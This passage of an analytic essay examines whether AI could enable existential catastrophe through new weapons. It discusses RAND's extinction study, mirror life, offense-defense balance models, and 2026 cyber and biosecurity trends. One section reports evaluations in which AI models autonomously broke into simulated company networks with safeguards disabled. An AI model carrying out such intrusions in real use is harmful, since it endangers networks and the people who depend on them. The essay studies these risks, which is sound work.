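The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization concerned with human extinction, replied that RAND had chosen the wrong threshold. It saw no reason for a future AI to limit itself to the three methods the researchers chose, and doubted that people could predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. It also argued that controlling a population doesn't require killing all of it. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the country's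 nine million people. Once in control, the Observatory argued, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The complaint about the three methods is fair, since showing that some weapons fall short is weak evidence that the rest do. The Rotterdam comparison is less convincing. Other countries endured much heavier bombing without surrendering, and the occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years, whereas an existential catastrophe has to be permanent. The comparison also concerns AI taking power, which is a different route to catastrophe from people using weapons.

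The Observatory is still right that extinction is too narrow a test, since a catastrophe can be existential even if some people survive. If a weapon controlled by humans caused such a catastrophe without killing everyone, it would most likely do so through a collapse from which the survivors never recovered.

Humanity's long-term survival after a catastrophe would depend on more than the number of survivors. If one person in 10,000 lived, a city of a million would have about 100 people left, with no working power or water and perhaps no contact with anyone elsewhere. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the RAND researchers say there could be a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving population, because that population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. They also note that a hostile actor might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill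 nearly everyone. RAND's results therefore make immediate extinction look very difficult but leave much uncertainty about existential catastrophe.

### Weapons nobody has invented

RAND's three cases all start from threats that people already recognize, while the physicist Michael Nielsen is more concerned with threats they don't. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he writes of "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easily executed and nearly ungovernable ways to end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage on a world scale. In a later talk, *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that artificial superintelligence, or AI that outperforms humans at virtually every cognitive task, might quickly find recipes that people would take centuries to discover on their own, or would never discover. He says that no one yet knows of a recipe for ruin.

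Nielsen's notes are largely about why that should not be reassuring. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. His doubt seemed reasonable, because bringing two inert lumps of metal together is a plausible way to destroy a city only to someone who understands a good deal of modern physics.

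One might object that if there were easy ways to destroy the world, one would have occurred naturally by now. Nielsen answers that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years, while someone who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium. Fire is practically unknown there, and the inhabitants would think a global inferno absurd. Once they had learned enough chemistry, one of them could start one with a spark and a little oxygen.

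This is a good argument against confidence that no such weapon exists, but it is not evidence that one does, because an invented planet can show only that the idea is coherent. The atomic bomb is also an imperfect precedent. It surprised an expert, but it could not end humanity, and by Nielsen's own figure the Manhattan Project cost about $20 billion or more in today's money. Nobody knows the facts about nature that determine what superintelligence would find. It is easier to be confident that AI will search. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing before their release in November 2026.

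Mirror life is the most concrete candidate so far. Many of the molecules in living things can be left-handed or right-handed, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. Some scientists think that immune systems would fail to recognize such an organism, and Amodei adds that existing enzymes might be unable to break it down. It could then spread unchecked and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. Isolated communities were the main obstacle to extinction in RAND's pathogen case, but they might be much less safe from an organism that spread through the whole biosphere.

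In 2024 a group of prominent scientists published a warning about this. According to the accompanying report, mirror bacteria could plausibly be created within "the next one to few decades". Amodei stresses the substantial uncertainty about both whether anyone could make them and what they would do. If the estimate is right, AI Impacts' objection holds for the next few years but may not hold for much longer. Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI, far more capable than any that existed when he wrote in 2026, might discover how to make mirror life much sooner.

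For now, making it would depend on a few specialists, and many of those who had been working toward it publicly gave up the work when they issued the warning, according to Nielsen. Their refusal protects people only as long as the work can't be done without them. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is therefore the most relevant one here, because it concerns whether a model can replace rare experts. In September 2026, the company judged that its best model had not reached that threshold.

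## Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers

AI Impacts objects that AI should also speed up the work that protects people. Far more people want vaccines than want plagues, and they have far more money. But defenders might gain less from AI than attackers. Even equal gains could favor attackers, because they can shift the balance between offense and defense.

### The historical record

Tabarrok argues that even technological revolutions have rarely shifted the balance between attackers and defenders much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and cyberattacks have neither died out nor become overwhelming. People in the 1970s would probably have expected disaster if told that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable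 change in biological attacks. Tabarrok also relies on the flat long-run trend in war deaths.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold the territory they conquer, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore helps each side attack but also leaves it more exposed to attack, so the balance of power may hardly change.

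Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, objected that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense because so much else affects them. Machine guns and barbed wire, the usual examples of technology that favored defenders, shaped the First World War, which killed millions. Stewart also pointed out that cannons ended the advantage of castles, so technology can clearly shift the balance even if the death rate doesn't show it. He weakly agreed that the balance is a bad guide to what AI will do, but made an exception for violence by groups other than states. Improvised explosives, for example, are cheap to use and very expensive to guard against.

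The genome figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Cheap sequencing lets people read DNA, but the main obstacle for past weapons programs seems to have been practical laboratory skill. If sequencing never removed that obstacle, we can infer little from the lack of attacks about a technology that might remove it.

Two other replies challenge the explanation. Wei Dai noted that it doesn't fit the case that opens Tabarrok's essay, a crazy person who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon, because such a person has nothing to defend. David Manheim went further, arguing that if the need to defend kept the balance stable in the past, people should worry more about AI and biology, where that need may be absent. This seems right, and it limits Tabarrok's case to attackers who expect to live with the consequences.

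Another commenter accepted that the balance between attack and defense eventually settles, but asked how long that takes and what happens in the meantime. The commenter's example was the Mongols' logistics, an advantage that lasted 60 years. A temporary advantage usually averages out over the centuries, but not if it leads to an existential catastrophe, because nobody could recover from that.

### What happens when both sides improve

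A traditional way to state the balance is as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this assumes an attacker would need $6 million to defeat a defender who spends $2 million, which need not be true. A wall along half a border is nearly useless, since the attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. The balance depends on how much both sides invest as well as on the ratio between their investments.

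Their main result is that, in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks, rising investment first favors the attacker and later favors the defender. In the cyber model, both sides search for flaws in the same software. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it, because the defender fixes whatever it finds. If there are N flaws, and the attacker and defender find A and D of them at random, the attacker can expect to have

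A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. A simplified version makes the pattern easier to see. Suppose both sides are equally good, and each finds any given flaw with probability p. The chance that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is then p(1 − p). The table applies this to a program with ten flaws, and assumes that each flaw is independent of the others.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Chance that only the attacker finds it | Expected number of usable flaws | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
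|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 9% |

When an attacker and a defender are both bad at finding flaws, the attacker finds few. As both improve, the attacker finds more, and the defender usually finds different ones. Once both are very good, the defender has found nearly all the flaws the attacker has. AI that improved both sides equally could therefore increase the risk for years before reducing it. If the attacker needs only one way in, the defender has to become almost perfect before the risk gets low.

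The model leaves out several important factors. AI tools may be similar enough to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe say would favor the defender. But programmers keep writing new software with new flaws, so a defender has to find them faster than they appear. Fixes also protect only the machines on which people have installed them. If both sides find 90 percent of flaws but only 60 percent of a defender's machines receive a fix in time, the chance that a given flaw is usable on a given machine is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or about 41 percent, compared with 9 percent if every machine receives the fix in time.

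Not every kind of conflict eventually turns in the defender's favor. The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every route of attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense can. If 10 missiles attack a ship and it fires one interceptor at each, with an 80 percent chance of hitting, then on average 2 missiles get through. With 100 missiles and 100 interceptors, the ratio is the same but an average of 20 get through, which puts the ship in much more danger.

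### Cybersecurity in 2026

AI's help to attackers and defenders is easiest to observe in computer security, although even very damaging cyberattacks would probably come nowhere near causing human extinction.

AI models have recently become better at attacking computer networks. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI has since tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the quickest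 took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. No security team was watching the network, so the test gives a good idea of what an attacker can now do, but it is a poor measure of whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A defender with an equally capable model might have found the same routes first and closed them.

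AI can also help defenders. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Verifying a program used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. If a proof rules out a whole class of flaws, attackers can't find any flaws of that class, however good their AI becomes.

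The proofs cover less than the number of libraries suggests. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they apply to 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a modeled computing environment. Proofs about code also don't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that when AI models reached real companies' systems during security tests last summer, most got in by basic means, including exposed credentials.

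Outside the laboratory, defenders seemed at first to be keeping up. In the same September article, Martin says that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin also reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month (2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Then on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin notes that the attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness (2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

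That last detail suggests that defenders' main problem is acting on what they know. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that there have been more flaws than attackers could exploit. Many organizations with poor security may therefore have been safe only because nobody got around to attacking them, and cheap AI labor removes that protection. The NCSC's Dave Chismon also thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker can tolerate an AI agent that breaks things, but a hospital or bank can't easily accept that risk in its own systems.

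### Why biology may be harder to defend

A software company can write one fix and send it to every customer. Protecting people from a new disease means detecting the disease, then developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine or treatment and getting it to billions of people. Meanwhile, the disease spreads without any help from the attacker. Amodei writes that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", in a passage quoted by a 2026 essay in The Course Correct, though he thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence for such an important claim, but the reasons for expecting an asymmetry don't depend on it.

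Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions help explain why defending against such attacks is difficult. A fixed piece of software has a limited number of flaws, so a defender can hope to find nearly all of them. Defenders have no comparable list of diseases to work through. Chris Said, who also commented on Tabarrok, imagined hundreds of new viruses, each needing its own vaccine. People might not accept hundreds of vaccines, and the immune system limits how well any one vaccine can work against many viruses. Giving defenders better AI may not solve this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one.

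Said's alternatives were isolation and some form of sterilization, such as widespread ultraviolet light. He liked neither, but unlike vaccines, they can work without anyone knowing which disease is coming. If defenders can gain the advantage over attackers in biology, as they might in software, it will probably be through general protections like these. AI can help design them, but somebody still has to pay for them and install them in buildings.

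Defenders need factories, but attackers face physical obstacles too. The trials of novices suggest that AI helps much more with biological problems on a computer than with laboratory work, so an attacker needs more than information. The asymmetry arises after a successful release, when the attacker has finished but the defender still has most of the work to do.

### More than one balance

The Course Correct argues that there is more than one offense–defense balance, and that assuming there is only one is the most important misconception about the subject. The cost of attack relative to defense depends on who is fighting, where, and what the attacker wants. In its example, a country might have to spend three times as much as its neighbor to seize half the neighbor's territory, but only as much as its neighbor to seize all of it, because the defender's small population would be spread too thin.

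Biology probably favors attackers less when their goal is to kill everyone than when it is to kill many people, since killing everyone is much harder. Defenders who could not prevent a terrible pandemic might still protect enough isolated communities for humanity to recover. This difference matters a great deal for existential risk because evidence that biology favors the attacker usually concerns killing many people, and it doesn't follow that the attacker is also favored when trying to kill everyone.

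The essay's other main point is that a defense against one enemy can make another more dangerous. It describes a hypothetical country that builds impenetrable walls along its borders. A second neighbor has stockpiled contagious weapons but never used them, for fear that the disease would come back across the border. The walls remove that fear. Real walls would hardly stop an epidemic, but the example shows a weakness in Tabarrok's explanation. Even among states, the need to defend themselves restrains attackers only while they are exposed to their own weapons.

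The author still wants better defenses, and objects mainly to relying on them instead of diplomacy and competent institutions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favors, because the goal either way is to push it further toward defense. That is sensible policy advice, but it is less helpful for judging AI Impacts' objection, which depends on whether defenders will keep up.

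### Whether dangers are worse if they come sooner

AI Impacts' argument from faster discovery assumes that risks to humanity are more threatening if faced sooner. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell challenge this premise in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), using an economic model of technology and safety to argue that faster progress can raise the risk in the short run and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. One reason is that a civilization that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. The other is that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they will give up more for safety.

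Reaching good defenses sooner can reduce the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose a dangerous period carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year and ends when good defenses arrive. If it lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 40 percent. If AI doubles the pace of everything, the period lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to about 22 percent.

But the danger may come from each discovery rather than each passing year. Ten discoveries that each carry a 5 percent risk together carry a risk of about 40 percent, however quickly they come. If faster progress leaves less time to prepare for each one and raises the risk per discovery to 8 percent, the total becomes about 57 percent.

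Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers depends largely on whether protective work can speed up as much as everything else. One commenter on Tabarrok, though not fully convinced by the idea, suggested that if some defensive steps take a fixed amount of time, speeding up everything else could favor attackers. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to exploit a flaw, while the defender needs 10 days to find it and 14 to install the fix, so the defender finishes six days ahead. If AI makes both the attack and the search for the flaw ten times faster but installation still takes 14 days, the attacker needs 3 days and the defender 15.

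More cognitive labor can only partly shorten the delays in vaccine trials, construction and legislation. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's result also depends on society choosing to spend money on safety, and they accept that bad policy could undo it. Their model is a good reason to reject the premise as a general rule, but AI that sped up weapons more than protection would still be dangerous. The model also doesn't capture the premise about wider access, because it deals with overall progress.

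### Whether the argument condemns all technology

*Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a LessWrong post by an AI researcher, replies point by point to AI Impacts' list. It grants that some technologies could endanger humanity and that AI will speed up and spread technology of every kind. But it argues that AI could also save people, and that if humanity can't handle "Nukes 2.0" from AI, it probably couldn't handle them from human effort either. It concludes that the catastrophic tools argument is "fundamentally an argument against technological progress in general", and its author thinks such progress is generally good.

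The catastrophic tools argument can apply to many technologies and still be true of each. Printing and electricity presumably brought dangerous inventions closer too, even though people were right to welcome them. Someone can also accept the argument and still think AI is worth having.

The comparison with human effort is more persuasive, but it assumes that the same weapon would reach the same people at about the same pace. Nuclear weapons have stayed in the hands of a few states, but software can spread more widely because it costs very little to copy. Martin reports that the NCSC already attributes the falling cost of cyberattacks largely to widely available hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". If AI could one day give expert help with weapons to anyone with a computer, humanity's experience with nuclear weapons would be a poor guide.

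Elsewhere in the post, the author suggests that the world is probably safer with several nuclear powers than with one, and for similar reasons tends to favor open-source AI, at least at its 2024 level. Spreading power may be safer among governments that can deter one another, but deterrence is much less likely to work on a lone attacker whom nobody can identify or who doesn't mind dying.
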